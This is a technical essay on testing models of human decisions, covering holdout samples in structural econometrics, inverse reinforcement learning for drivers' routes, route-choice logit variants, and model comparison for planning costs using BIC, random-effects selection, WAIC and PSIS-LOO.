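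In that case the chi-square statistic would always be zero, so comparing it with a threshold would be pointless. In less extreme cases, a threshold that ignores fitting is too high. Suppose a softmax model of two choices at 11 ages has a constant and a linear age trend. If neither parameter were fitted, the 5% threshold for the sum of the 11 statistics would be 19.7. Estimating both removes two degrees of freedom and lowers the threshold to 16.9.

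No such simple correction works for the career model. Five choices at 11 ages leave 44 free shares, half the number of parameters Eisenhauer and colleagues estimated. With that many parameters, fitting the model can bring the predicted shares much closer to the data, so a cutoff of 9.49 is too lenient. The parameters can't be chosen only to match the shares, though, because they must also fit wages and each man's history. The tests at different ages also aren't independent, since the same men appear year after year.

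Keane and Wolpin also chose the extra terms after seeing where the basic model failed. Even a correct threshold for the final model would not account for that search. The new terms may well reflect real effects, since returning to school after years of work is plausibly costly, but a good fit is weak evidence for terms chosen to produce it.

### Matching the shares and missing the transitions

Yearly shares also leave out who moves where. Suppose half of all workers are in blue-collar and half in white-collar jobs every year, and consider three models of how they choose:

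- **Random choice.** Each man picks an occupation by a coin flip every year.
- **Two types.** Half the men choose blue-collar work with a probability of 90% each year, and the other half with a probability of 10%.
- **Switching costs.** All men are alike, but changing occupation is costly, so each man stays where he is with a probability of 82%.

| | Random choice | Two types | Switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
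| In blue-collar work each year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same occupation as last year | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Back in the old occupation a year after switching | 50% | 50% | 18% |

A table of yearly shares can't distinguish any of these models. A table of one-year transitions can rule out random choice, but separating the other two models takes at least three years of each man's history. A man of the first type who spends a year in an office was probably there by chance and is likely to go back, whereas a man who switched despite the penalty for switching has no particular reason to.

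The two surviving models have very different rewards. If the men consider only the current year and the rationality coefficient is 1, the two-type model needs a preference of 2.2 for the favored occupation and no switching cost, while the other model needs a switching cost of 1.5 and no preference.

The career model's likelihood uses whole histories, so the transitions influenced its parameters. But the shares alone don't show how well the model captured those transitions. The main comparison in Eisenhauer and colleagues has the same limitation. They simulated 10,000 men from the fitted model and plotted average wages and the blue-collar share by age. Both match the data well, but neither depends directly on who changed jobs.

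### Why an ideal Bayesian would not hold data out

The theoretical case for holding data out is less simple than it looks, even though a holdout is the obvious remedy when modelers have tuned the fit. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, suggested that holdouts might discourage modelers from exaggerating fit. They worked out the argument formally in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (2013).

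They imagine a government that pays some randomly chosen families a subsidy for sending their children to school. It wants to know what a larger subsidy would do, but the experiment tested only one amount. So it hires two modelers, whose models both have the form

$$y_i=\beta x_i+\theta s_i+u_i$$

where y is school attendance, s is the subsidy, u is noise and x is a household characteristic. The models disagree about which characteristic matters. Each also contains a theoretical restriction, θ = β, which means that families respond to the subsidy as they respond to differences in x. This is what makes the models useful, because ordinary differences between families then help to estimate the effect of the subsidy.

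An ideal Bayesian would use all the data to compute each model's marginal likelihood, which BIC approximates, and would weight the models' predictions accordingly. Under squared-error loss, any other prediction has a higher expected loss than this weighted average, by the square of the distance between them. Holding data out while weighing the models discards information, so it can only raise the expected loss.

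### How a holdout discourages data mining

The ideal requires honest modelers, and Schorfheide and Wolpin assume that the government pays each modeler according to the log marginal likelihood he reports. A modeler who has all the data can raise it in two ways:

1. He drops the restriction θ = β, which lets the model fit more closely.
2. He looks up the best-fitting parameter values and claims that he considered values near them plausible all along.

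The marginal likelihood normally penalizes flexibility because it averages over many parameter values that fit badly. If a modeler centers the prior on the best fit, the penalty shrinks as he concentrates the prior more tightly there. In the limit, he reports the maximized likelihood with no penalty. BIC has a similar weakness if he tries many models and reports BIC only for the last, since it counts that model's parameters but not the search.

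Under the holdout scheme, the modelers see only some of the outcomes and must state a probability distribution for the effect that the full experiment will show. The government pays them the log of the probability density they gave to the actual result. If a modeler believes p but reports q, his expected payment falls by the KL divergence from p to q, so he does best by reporting what he believes. Once the government has weighed the models, it releases the rest of the data and the modelers re-estimate their parameters, so the final estimates use all the data.

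Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated this with 1,000 families, half of whom received the subsidy. The extra loss compared with the ideal Bayesian was much larger without a holdout. The best design they tried withheld half the sample, either the whole treatment group or the whole control group. Withholding more data leaves more for testing the models but makes the modelers' estimates worse.

Surprisingly, holding data out helped mostly by limiting the damage from dropping θ = β, rather than by improving the choice of model. Data mining hardly changed which model ranked first, but modelers who dropped θ = β estimated the subsidy's effect as little more than the difference in average attendance between the two groups, which the government could have computed without them. The holdout was mediocre at ranking models. Averaged over possible subsidy effects, even the best design picked the ideal Bayesian's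 preferred model only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The simulation also assumes that one of the two original models is true, so changing a model after seeing the data can only do harm. Keane and Wolpin's basic model, by contrast, was clearly wrong about persistence, and they would have been foolish to keep it. A holdout could have shown whether the added terms described young men in general or only the men in the sample, but not which terms to try.

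Schorfheide and Wolpin know of no government that has used holdouts this way. In practice, researchers usually withhold data from themselves, and the argument then works only if they behave as though they had never seen the withheld data.

Withholding a whole treatment group also tests whether the model can forecast behavior under a new policy, which withholding a random set of people does not. Keane and Wolpin (2007) recommend this test for models meant to predict large policy changes in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) advise holding back some experimental variation for it.

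### How many types of teacher?

In *The Determinants of Teachers' Occupational Choice*, Lang and Palacios (2018) modeled college graduates' choice between teaching and other work. To decide how many unobserved types to include, they fitted versions with different numbers of types to 80% of the sample and scored them on the other 20%. They repeated the split and ranked the models by cross-validation, although Ransom describes the procedure as a single split without cross-validation.

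Even the model with no unobserved types fitted well within the sample. A researcher looking at the usual table of fit could easily have stopped at two or three types, but BIC favored seven and cross-validation favored nine. BIC penalizes extra parameters heavily, so it was expected to favor fewer types than cross-validation. Adding types beyond six improved predictive accuracy noticeably less, so the exact number matters less than the finding that two or three are too few.

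Lang and Palacios found that the number of types affected their conclusions about teachers' pay as well as the model's predictions. Held-out data exposed a weakness here that the in-sample fit had hidden. This doesn't mean that there are nine kinds of graduate, because several types may stand in for a continuous range of tastes or for some other feature that the model lacks.

Choosing the best model by its holdout score also makes that score too optimistic. If nine models predicted equally well and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best score would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. An unbiased estimate needs data from a further set of people, whose data played no part in the choice. Even then, the estimate applies only to people like those in the sample. *Don't Hold Out On Me* (2025) points out that cross-validation involves an assumed population as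 well as a fitted model, and a random fifth of one survey comes from the same population as the rest.

### What economists report today

Ransom's lecture suggests that practice has changed little since 1997. He tells students that most evidence of fit is ad hoc, because researchers choose what to show. They typically compare choice frequencies in the data with the model's probabilities, and sometimes also compare transitions. Some check the model on a holdout sample, but automated searches over specifications, which are routine in machine learning, are still uncommon in this field.

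One of Ransom's examples is a 2020 study of schooling and youth crime by Fu, Grau and Rivera. For young people whose parents have little education, the data and the model give these figures:

| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ever arrested | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Always enrolled and never arrested | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Held back a grade | 7.3% | 8.0% |

The first two rows are harder to match than yearly shares because they depend on each person's whole history. A model that got the arrest rate right each year but spread the arrests over too many people would overstate the share ever arrested. But the table can't show whether the model would do as well on young people outside the sample, or whether another reward would fit equally well.

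## Drivers' routes: reward models against direct models of behavior

GPS loggers record every one of the dozens of choices in a taxi trip across a city. This gives researchers enough data to compare a reward model with a direct behavior model, which doesn't use a reward. In an early comparison on taxi trips, the reward model did much better, largely because the direct models had too few examples of each turn. Later reward models for routes had so many weights that they were close to being direct models.

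### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a reward to GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The states are the area's 300,000 road segments, and the actions are the 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. The reward has a weight for each of 22 route features: mileage by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that these weights don't depend on the driver's destination, so they could use every trip to estimate a single set of weights.

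The rationality model is softmax choice with the soft Bellman equation and no discounting. Because a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left, the model simplifies to a softmax over whole routes:

$$P(\text{route})=\frac{\exp\{\theta\cdot f(\text{route})\}}{\sum_{\text{route}'}\exp\{\theta\cdot f(\text{route}')\}}$$

Here f contains the route's feature totals and θ contains the weights. To save computation, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed set of reasonable routes instead of all possible ones.

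They dropped about 30% of the 13,000 recorded trips because they were too short, too noisy or went in circles. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model each trip's start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
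| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax at each turn, no later errors | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Same weights, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route score better than every alternative by a clear margin, and gives no probabilities. The third model follows the early Bayesian method, which assumes that people don't foresee their own later errors.

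All five are reward models, and the two that give probabilities use the same features. The softmax over whole routes gives the average trip almost three times the probability that the other model does, because it is based on a different assumption about how drivers plan and err. Ziebart and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the log probabilities come from the training trips or from withheld trips. The inconsistency probably matters little, because 22 weights can't overfit about 1,850 trips by much.

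### Predicting turns without a reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) compared a reward model with direct models of behavior in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a second study of the same drivers. They trained the models on 80% of the trips and used them to predict 55,725 decisions at intersections where the driver had a real choice.

The direct models are Markov models, which predict a driver's choice at an intersection from what past drivers did there. One version counts only past drivers who arrived by the same last few road segments. Another divides the map into a grid and counts only those who were heading for the same cell.

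| Model | Turns predicted correctly | Log probability per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Best Markov model using recent segments | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Best Markov model using the destination | 85.8% | −0.319 |
| Reward model | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Reward model with time of day and traffic | 93.2% | −0.201 |

The direct models became less accurate when given more information. The destination model was most accurate, predicting 85.8% of turns, when a single cell covered the whole map and the destination was therefore ignored. With four million cells it predicted only 59.3%, because few past drivers had been at the same intersection on their way to the same cell. Looking back 100 segments instead of one also lowered accuracy, from 85.8% to 79.3%, when the model had to guess if no history matched.

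The gap was wider for whole routes. The reward model matched 61.0% of trips, and the best Markov model matched 30.1%. Predicting the fastest route matched 44.0%, so even a reward not fitted to the taxi data beat the direct model, because it can be used to plan a route to any address.

People disagree about the best route, so no model of drivers in general could match every trip. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students how they would make a familiar trip in various conditions, and no more than eight chose the same route. A model that predicts one route for everybody would be right for at most 38% of those students.

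### How much data each model needs

A table with a separate probability for each combination of move and destination in Pittsburgh would have 900,000 × 300,000 entries, or 270 billion. The first reward model has 22 weights and needs far less data, because a driver who avoids left turns in one suburb provides evidence about left turns everywhere.

However, the reward model can't learn anything its features leave out. Suppose drivers tend to pass a certain hotel in the hope of picking up a fare. If no feature records hotels, the reward model will mispredict their turns near it however many trips it is trained on, while a direct model will learn the habit from enough trips.

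We can estimate how many trips are enough. If a direct model estimates the chance of one turn from n past trips, sampling error costs it about 1/(2n) log units per prediction on average. The reward model estimates its few weights from all trips, so it has little sampling error, but it has a fixed KL divergence D from the true probabilities. The direct model wins when

$$n>\frac{1}{2D}$$

If drivers turn toward the hotel 60% of the time and the reward model predicts 53%, D is 0.01 and the direct model needs about 50 trips through that junction to the same destination to predict as well. If drivers turn 90% of the time and the reward model predicts 50%, D is 0.37 and a handful of trips is enough. The taxi data had several thousand trips spread over a whole city, so most combinations of junction and destination had none.

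A direct model can also be a neural network instead of a lookup table. A network that sees the type of each road and the direction of the destination can also generalize from one junction to another. Behavior cloning in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked likewise uses neural networks to predict players' moves. The Pittsburgh results show that a reward model beats lookup tables on sparse data, but not that it beats direct models in general.

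### A reward with a free weight for every road

One remedy for missing features is to give every road segment its own weight. The second Pittsburgh model did this, with a penalty on large weights. Separate weights make the reward much more like a direct model.

With a single destination, the two are the same thing. Let π(a|s) be any direct model of drivers heading there, and define the reward as

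$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Every direct model for one destination can be rewritten as a reward model whose reward is log π, where π is the direct model's choice probabilities. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the soft Bellman equation then has the solution V = 0 in every state. Q equals log π, the exponentials in the softmax add up to 1, and the reward model's choice probabilities are exactly π. Both models therefore get the same held-out score on any data.

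With many destinations the reward model is still more restricted, because a road's weight has to be the same for all drivers, wherever they are going. But if it is fitted by maximum likelihood without a penalty, its expected number of trips on each road segment equals the observed number, whatever reasons drivers had for taking it, because maximum likelihood matches feature totals and each segment is a feature here.

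### Google's route model

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, built a model of this kind for the world's roads. It has 360 million segment weights and a neural network that computes a further reward from features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. They fitted it to 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million from different days in the same two weeks.

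Before training the global model, they compared several types of reward in nine urban areas, including Syracuse and Manila. The table gives their results for car trips. All four fitted models use the same rationality model.

| Reward | Log probability per trip | Exact route matched | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 68.2% |
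| Weighted sum of features | −3.93 | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network | −3.59 | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| Free weight per segment | −26.75 | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Network and free weights | −2.88 | 50.3% | 70.9% |

A model with only a separate free weight for each road segment matches more routes than the weighted sum of features, but its log probability is very poor. This can happen because matching considers only the model's best route, so it misses the overconfidence that log probability penalizes. The model is probably overconfident because Barnes and colleagues started all their models from hand-tuned costs. A network or a weighted sum can become less certain by shrinking all of those costs together, but separate segment weights can't easily do this, especially with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

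The global model matched 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues rejected a direct behavior model without testing it, because it would have to run at every step of every route a user requests. With a reward, they can store one number per road segment and find the best route with a fast search.

Some large free weights in the fitted model correct errors in the map. The largest one in Nottingham gives a positive reward to a road segment that Google's data listed as private because it had a gate. The gate was never closed, and drivers went straight through. In Spokane, a large negative weight marks a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These weights improve the predictions, but they don't represent drivers' preferences.

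Testing on later days also favors weights for individual streets, since the test trips use the same roads as the training trips. The weight of a Nottingham street provides no information about a new street or another city. Barnes and colleagues found that models trained on one region did worse in others, which could mean that drivers' preferences differ between regions or that the features miss different things in each.

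Barnes and colleagues also varied the rationality model. In their method, drivers weigh all routes by softmax for the next H road segments and assume they will follow the best route from there. H = 10 matched 50.3% of car trips, against 50.1% for softmax all the way to the destination and 49.9% for H = 1. They suggest that people consider many options nearby and approximate the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because the lead over the next-best model is only 0.23 percentage points (p = 0.051). Changing the reward had a much larger effect than changing the rationality model.

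### Too much probability for near-identical routes

Softmax over whole routes overpredicts an option that splits into several nearly identical routes, and adding more weights doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose drivers can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and the tunnel has two exits that rejoin at the destination a hundred meters later. All three routes take equally long. Drivers who care only about time should split evenly between bridge and tunnel, but softmax gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the tunnel. If the tunnel had nine exits, the prediction would be 90%.

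The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two routes' probabilities depends only on those two routes. The model gives each tunnel route an independent private shock, but a driver who dislikes tunnels today dislikes both routes.

This error distorts the inferred reward too. If half the drivers take the bridge, the softmax can reproduce that only by giving the bridge an extra reward of log 2, or 0.69. With nine tunnel exits, the extra reward would be log 9, or 2.2. The fitted model would then appear to show that drivers prefer bridges, although the extra reward only compensates for the number of tunnel exits on the map.

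Ziebart and colleagues used a similar three-route network in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue for the equal thirds. They objected to the rival model, which applies softmax at each turn and assumes no later errors. It gives the bridge a probability of one half on the way out, when the first choice is between bridge and tunnel, but one third on the way back, when all three roads separate at once. They argued that equally good routes should have equal probabilities wherever the forks are. They were right that the position of the forks shouldn't matter, but equal thirds is the wrong answer when two of the routes are almost the same.

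### Nested recursive logit

Transport researchers call the softmax over whole routes *recursive logit*. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) let the noise level differ from road to road. Each road segment k has a noise scale μ, the reciprocal of the rationality coefficient at the junction where the segment ends.

For the river crossing, let v be the value of either tunnel route and μ the noise scale at the fork between the exits. The value of entering the tunnel is then

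$$V=\mu\log\big(2e^{v/\mu}\big)=v+\mu\log 2$$

With a noise scale of 1 at the first junction, the probability of taking the bridge is 1/(1 + 2^μ). This is one third at μ = 1, as before, and 41% at μ = 0.5, and it approaches one half as μ approaches zero. When μ is small, the shocks distinguishing the two exits are small, so the second exit hardly makes the tunnel more attractive.

Mai and colleagues tested the nested model on 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, whose network has 7,459 road links. They couldn't estimate a separate noise scale for every link, so they made the scale depend on the link's travel time, the number of links leaving its end, and its *link size*, a measure of the traffic the model predicts there. Some versions also included link size in the reward to correct for overlap between routes. They held out a random 20% of trips, repeated this 40 times, and found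 that the nested model predicted the held-out trips better than recursive logit, with or without link size in the reward.

The nested model doesn't solve the problem for the trip back across the river, where all three roads leave the same junction. The model still gives them independent shocks, so the bridge again gets one third. Mai (2015), in *Recursive Network MEV Model for Route Choice Analysis*, allowed the shocks at one junction to be correlated, which gives a *cross-nested* model. The table shows the average log probability of held-out trips over 20 random splits. The last two columns divide each estimated penalty by the penalty for one unit of travel time.

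| Model | Log probability per trip | Left turn | Each extra link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | −3.34 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Nested, with link size | −3.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Cross-nested | −3.17 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Cross-nested, with link size | −3.07 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The cross-nested model leads the nested one by 0.17 on held-out trips, as much as when Mai fitted both to all the trips, so its extra flexibility isn't just fitting noise. The average held-out trip is about 19% more probable under the cross-nested model. But the estimated correlations depend only on how many links leave the junction, so the improvement doesn't confirm that drivers treat overlapping routes as one option.

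Drivers' apparent dislike of left turns, relative to travel time, is almost the same in all four models, so that estimate seems reliable. Their apparent dislike of passing through more links falls by about two thirds when the model allows correlated shocks, so relying on the nested model would greatly overstate their preference for routes with fewer junctions.

### LESS

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected the same flaw for robots that learn from people's movements. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths, most of them close to others, so there are no separate routes to count. Their model, LESS, divides each path's softmax weight by its total similarity to all the available paths:

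$$P(i)\propto\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j s(i,j)}$$

R is a path's reward, and the similarity s is largest for two paths with the same features and falls toward zero as their features differ. Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical routes, 0 between the bridge and either tunnel route, and s between the two tunnel routes. The probability of taking the bridge is then (1 + s)/(3 + s), which is one third at s = 0 and one half at s = 1. Unlike the nested model, LESS gives the same result in both directions.

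Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on 77 people online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. The control group had one good path on each side, and 19 of 40 people went left. The other group had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 15 of 37 people (41%) went left. Based on the control group's choices, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The second group's left–right choices are about 11 times as probable under LESS as under softmax.

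Bobu and colleagues rejected the softmax prediction at the 5% level but did not reject the LESS prediction. Their test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, even though it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for softmax from 0.01 to about 0.08. The result favors LESS, as one would expect, but it comes from one choice on a small grid. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two.

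Bobu and colleagues simulated people with known rewards to see how the choice of model affects the inferred reward. The model that the simulated people followed, whether LESS or softmax, recovered their rewards better than the other model did. Softmax learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one, because the number of alternatives changes the path's probability. In a test with a robot arm and 12 volunteers, LESS usually gave more consistent inferences from single demonstrations when the computer compared them with a small sample of possible paths. With all 12 demonstrations combined, softmax was more consistent. Nobody knew the volunteers' true rewards, so consistency doesn't show which model was more accurate.

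LESS also depends on the features used to measure similarity. If those features leave out whatever makes two tunnel exits different to a driver, such as a toll, the model will wrongly treat the exits as one option.

### When a direct model predicts better

If a direct model trained on plenty of data predicts held-out turns better than a reward model, something in the reward model is wrong. The cause could be a missing feature, the wrong kind of noise, a map error or a habit, and the score doesn't show which. Checking where the direct model predicts better can help narrow this down. An advantage on a few isolated roads suggests a missing feature or a map error like the Nottingham gate, while an advantage wherever many similar routes run side by side suggests the overlap problem. If a driver's last few turns help to predict the next one even when the destination is known, the driver may be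 following a habit or may know something about the traffic that the data omit.

A reward model that predicts worse than a direct model may still have a sound estimate of one trade-off. In Borlänge, for example, the left-turn penalty hardly changed when Mai improved the noise model. Conversely, adding free weights to the reward model can make it predict as well as the direct model without making the reward more accurate.

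For example, suppose that at the river crossing half the drivers take the bridge and a quarter use each tunnel exit. The reward r = log π reproduces these shares exactly. If the city then closes one exit, drivers who don't care which exit they use should still split evenly between bridge and tunnel. But this reward gives the remaining exit a penalty of 0.69 relative to the bridge, because only half of the tunnel's drivers used that exit before, so the model predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the bridge.

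*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this problem in general. Picking arbitrarily among the rewards that fit equally well often fails in a new environment, so Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average of a bounded set of these rewards, and they illustrate the method in simulations. Averaging is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it can't reveal that drivers see the two exits as interchangeable.

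Rawat and Rust point out that models without a reward can predict the effects of some policy changes if the historical data contain enough variation in policy. If the tunnel's exits had closed for repairs several times, a direct model that took closures into account could learn how drivers respond. The same records would also expose the error in r = log π, because its prediction of two thirds would be wrong on held-out days when an exit was closed.

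## Planning costs in a click-to-reveal task: information criteria and leave-one-out

The Mouselab-MDP task records some of the planning behind a choice, because people have to click to reveal the payoffs along a path before they choose it. *Measuring the costs of planning* (Felso, Jain and Lieder, 2020) proposed using these clicks to infer how costly each person finds planning. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) then compared 33 models of these costs. The model with all five candidate costs had the best score for the group, but it was the best model for almost no individual.

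### A spider in a web of cash

Participants lead a spider from the start of a web to its outer edge and collect the payoff at each node on the way. In Felso's main experiment, a first-level node holds a gain or loss of $2 or $4 in game money, a middle node $4 or $8, and an outer node $24 or $48. All payoffs start out hidden, and revealing one costs $1. Once the spider moves, the participant can't reveal any more.

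Outer nodes are the most useful to reveal. Half the time, a first click on one reveals a gain, averaging $36, and the spider can go there. Otherwise, the spider can take another path, whose expected payoff is zero. So the click is worth $18 on average before costs, compared with $3 for a middle node and $1.50 for a first-level node. Yet some people start with the nodes nearest the spider, and others don't click at all.

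### Planning effort as part of the reward

Felso models planning as a series of choices with its own reward. The state b is what the person knows about the payoffs so far, and the actions are to click on a hidden node or to stop and move the spider. Stopping is worth the expected payoff of the best path given b. The value of a click c is

$$Q(b,c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{payoff of the best path after seeing the node}\big]-\sum_j w_j f_j(b,c)$$

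where the f are cost features and the w are the weights that Felso infers. Softmax turns these values into click probabilities. The person in this model is a bounded planner who values each click as if it were the last one before moving.

| Cost feature | Value for a click |
|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2 or 3 for a first-level, middle or outer node |
| Effort | 1 for every click |
| Distance | Distance on the screen from the previous click |
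| Non-forward search | 1 if the node before it on the path is still hidden |
| Non-backward search | 1 if every node after it is still hidden (0 for outer nodes) |

Because the payoffs are known amounts of money, they fix the scale of the reward, so Felso can estimate the rationality coefficient separately from the weights. The model also assumes that people know which payoffs are possible at each level. Felso therefore fitted the model only to the last 20 of each person's 40 trials, when most people had already settled into a strategy.

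If someone doesn't look ahead, this model represents that as a dislike of looking ahead, which is part of the reward. Another model could represent the same clicks as the result of a limited ability to plan, which would be part of the rationality model instead.

A depth cost also explains a lack of planning better than it explains short-sighted planning. Leaving aside the $1 fee, a first click is worth 18 − 3w on an outer node and 1.5 − w on a first-level node, where w is the depth weight, and stopping is worth 0. The best choice is therefore an outer node when w is below 6 and stopping when w is above 6. No depth weight makes a first-level node the best choice, so other costs or softmax noise must account for people who start there.

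### Margins between the models

Felso fitted a model for each of the 32 subsets of the five features, plus one in which people click at random. Felso compared the models by BIC, converted into log Bayes factors. The table shows the full model's lead over the runner-up in four data sets, two of which came from another researcher's experiment with different payoffs.

| Where the large payoffs are | People | Lead (log units) | Lead per person |
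|---|---|---|---|
| Outer nodes | 122 | 156 | 1.3 |
| First-level nodes | 58 | 31 | 0.5 |
| Equal at all levels | 58 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Outer nodes, later study | 710 | 1,097 | 1.5 |

The log Bayes factor of 156 is large because it adds up small differences over many people. The full model gave the observed planning steps an average probability of 0.374, compared with 0.371 for the runner-up, which left out the effort cost, and 0.369 for the model without the depth cost.

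BIC was also an unnecessary approximation here, because Felso had already computed each person's likelihood on a grid of 31,104 combinations of weights and noise levels. Under a prior that treats all the combinations as equally plausible, the average of those likelihoods is the marginal likelihood.

Felso did not always follow BIC. A model with two more parameters, for discounting later payoffs and for diminishing returns to money, beat all the others by at least 63 log units. But when Felso simulated people from it, their number of clicks on outer nodes correlated only 0.23 with the real people's, compared with 0.59 for the five-cost model, so Felso kept the five-cost model. The same check could not separate the five-cost model from its two closest rivals. It is also lenient, because the correlation could be high even if the simulated people clicked twice as often as the real ones.

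### The best model for the group and for each person

Adding up BIC over people assumes that everyone follows the same model. Random-effects Bayesian model selection assumes instead that each person follows one of the candidates, and estimates how common each candidate is. If a share r_k of people follow model k, the probability that person n is one of them is

$$g_{nk}=\frac{r_k\,p(y_n\mid M_k)}{\sum_j r_j\,p(y_n\mid M_j)}$$

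where p(y_n | M_k) is the marginal likelihood of that person's clicks. The method begins with a prior worth one imaginary person per model, adds up the g values over real people to update the shares, and repeats until they settle. (The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about the shares.)

By this method, a model with only the distance cost best explained about 23 of Felso's 122 participants, and a model with only the effort cost about 20. The expected number for the full model was 0.03. Felso reports a share of 1% for the full model, but nearly all of that comes from the one imaginary person assigned to it, out of 155 real and imaginary people. The distance model has a 58% probability of being more common than every other candidate, which is called its *exceedance probability*.

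These results don't contradict the BIC ranking. Suppose 50 people care only about distance and 50 only about effort. The table gives each model's log marginal likelihood relative to the best model for that person.

| Model | Each distance person | Each effort person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Effort only | −20 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Both costs | −3 | −3 | −300 |

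The model with both costs comes out ahead by 700 log units, even though it isn't the best model for any single participant. It is the safest choice if everyone has to share one model, which is roughly why Felso kept the full model.

Felso's expected numbers, added up by feature, imply that the best model includes a distance cost for about 77 of the 122 people, effort for 44, non-forward search for 42, non-backward search for 28, and depth for only 20. This is a problem for the dissertation's proposal to use the depth weight as a measure of how far ahead a person tends to plan, because for most people the cost of moving the mouse explains the clicks at least as well as depth does.

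These counts are rough because the models are hard to tell apart. Felso simulated data from the three models with the best BIC scores, then tried to identify which model had generated the data. When the full model came out best, the data were almost equally likely to have come from any of the three.

### WAIC and PSIS-LOO

Felso used neither WAIC nor leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), which estimate how well a model would predict new data. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, explain how to compute both from a single fit. Let θ¹, …, θ^S be parameter values drawn from the posterior, and let y_i be one piece of the data, such as a click. Then

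$$\text{WAIC}=\sum_i\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s p(y_i\mid\theta^s)\Big)-\sum_i \operatorname{Var}_s\big[\log p(y_i\mid\theta^s)\big]$$

The first sum measures fit to the data already seen. The second penalizes flexibility, and it is large if small changes in the parameters greatly change the probability of particular clicks. Higher values are better in this form, but some software multiplies the result by −2, which makes lower values better. Vehtari and colleagues found WAIC unreliable when any of the variances exceeds about 0.4.

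LOO predicts each piece of data from all the others:

$$\text{LOO}=\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

Here y_{−i} is the data without y_i. Computing this directly means refitting the model for every i. For a model of radon levels in 919 houses, Vehtari and colleagues needed more than 20 hours to do so. Importance sampling took under five seconds. It reuses the draws from the full fit and gives each a weight of 1/p(y_i | θ^s), which cancels the influence of y_i:

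$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\approx\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta^s)}\Big)^{-1}$$

A few draws can dominate the estimate. If three draws give a click a probability of 0.5 and a fourth gives it 0.01, the fourth carries 94% of the total weight and the estimate falls to 0.04. A different sample of draws could easily have given 0.5.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) makes the estimate steadier. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, which describes long tails, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. The fitted shape parameter, *Pareto k*, measures how heavy the tail is:

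- Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the estimate converges quickly.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so the estimate converges more slowly.
- Above 1, even the mean does not exist, and more draws may not help.

The practical cutoff for k is 0.7. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested 37 combinations of models and data sets, with 100 runs of each, and concluded that PSIS-LOO is trustworthy only if every k is below this cutoff. If a few values are higher, the usual remedy is to refit the model without those data points. In a small data set on leukemia survival, Vehtari and colleagues found a typical error of 2.30 log units for WAIC and 1.33 for PSIS-LOO. Refitting the model without one problematic patient reduced the error to 0.11. A high k also marks an observation that the model predicts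 poorly and that strongly affects the fit.

With Felso's grid, leave-one-out would need no sampling. To leave out a trial, one divides out its likelihood at every grid point and recalculates the probabilities of the parameter combinations. The result is exact for the grid, so it doesn't require smoothing weights or checking k.

### Leaving out a click, a trial or a person

What LOO tests depends on what is left out. Leaving out a click tests whether the model can fill in one step of a search given the same person's other clicks, including later ones in the same trial. Leaving out a trial tests whether the inferred weights carry over to a new web, which suits Felso's aim of measuring individuals. Leaving out a person tests whether the model describes people whose data weren't used to fit it, which suits a claim about people in general.

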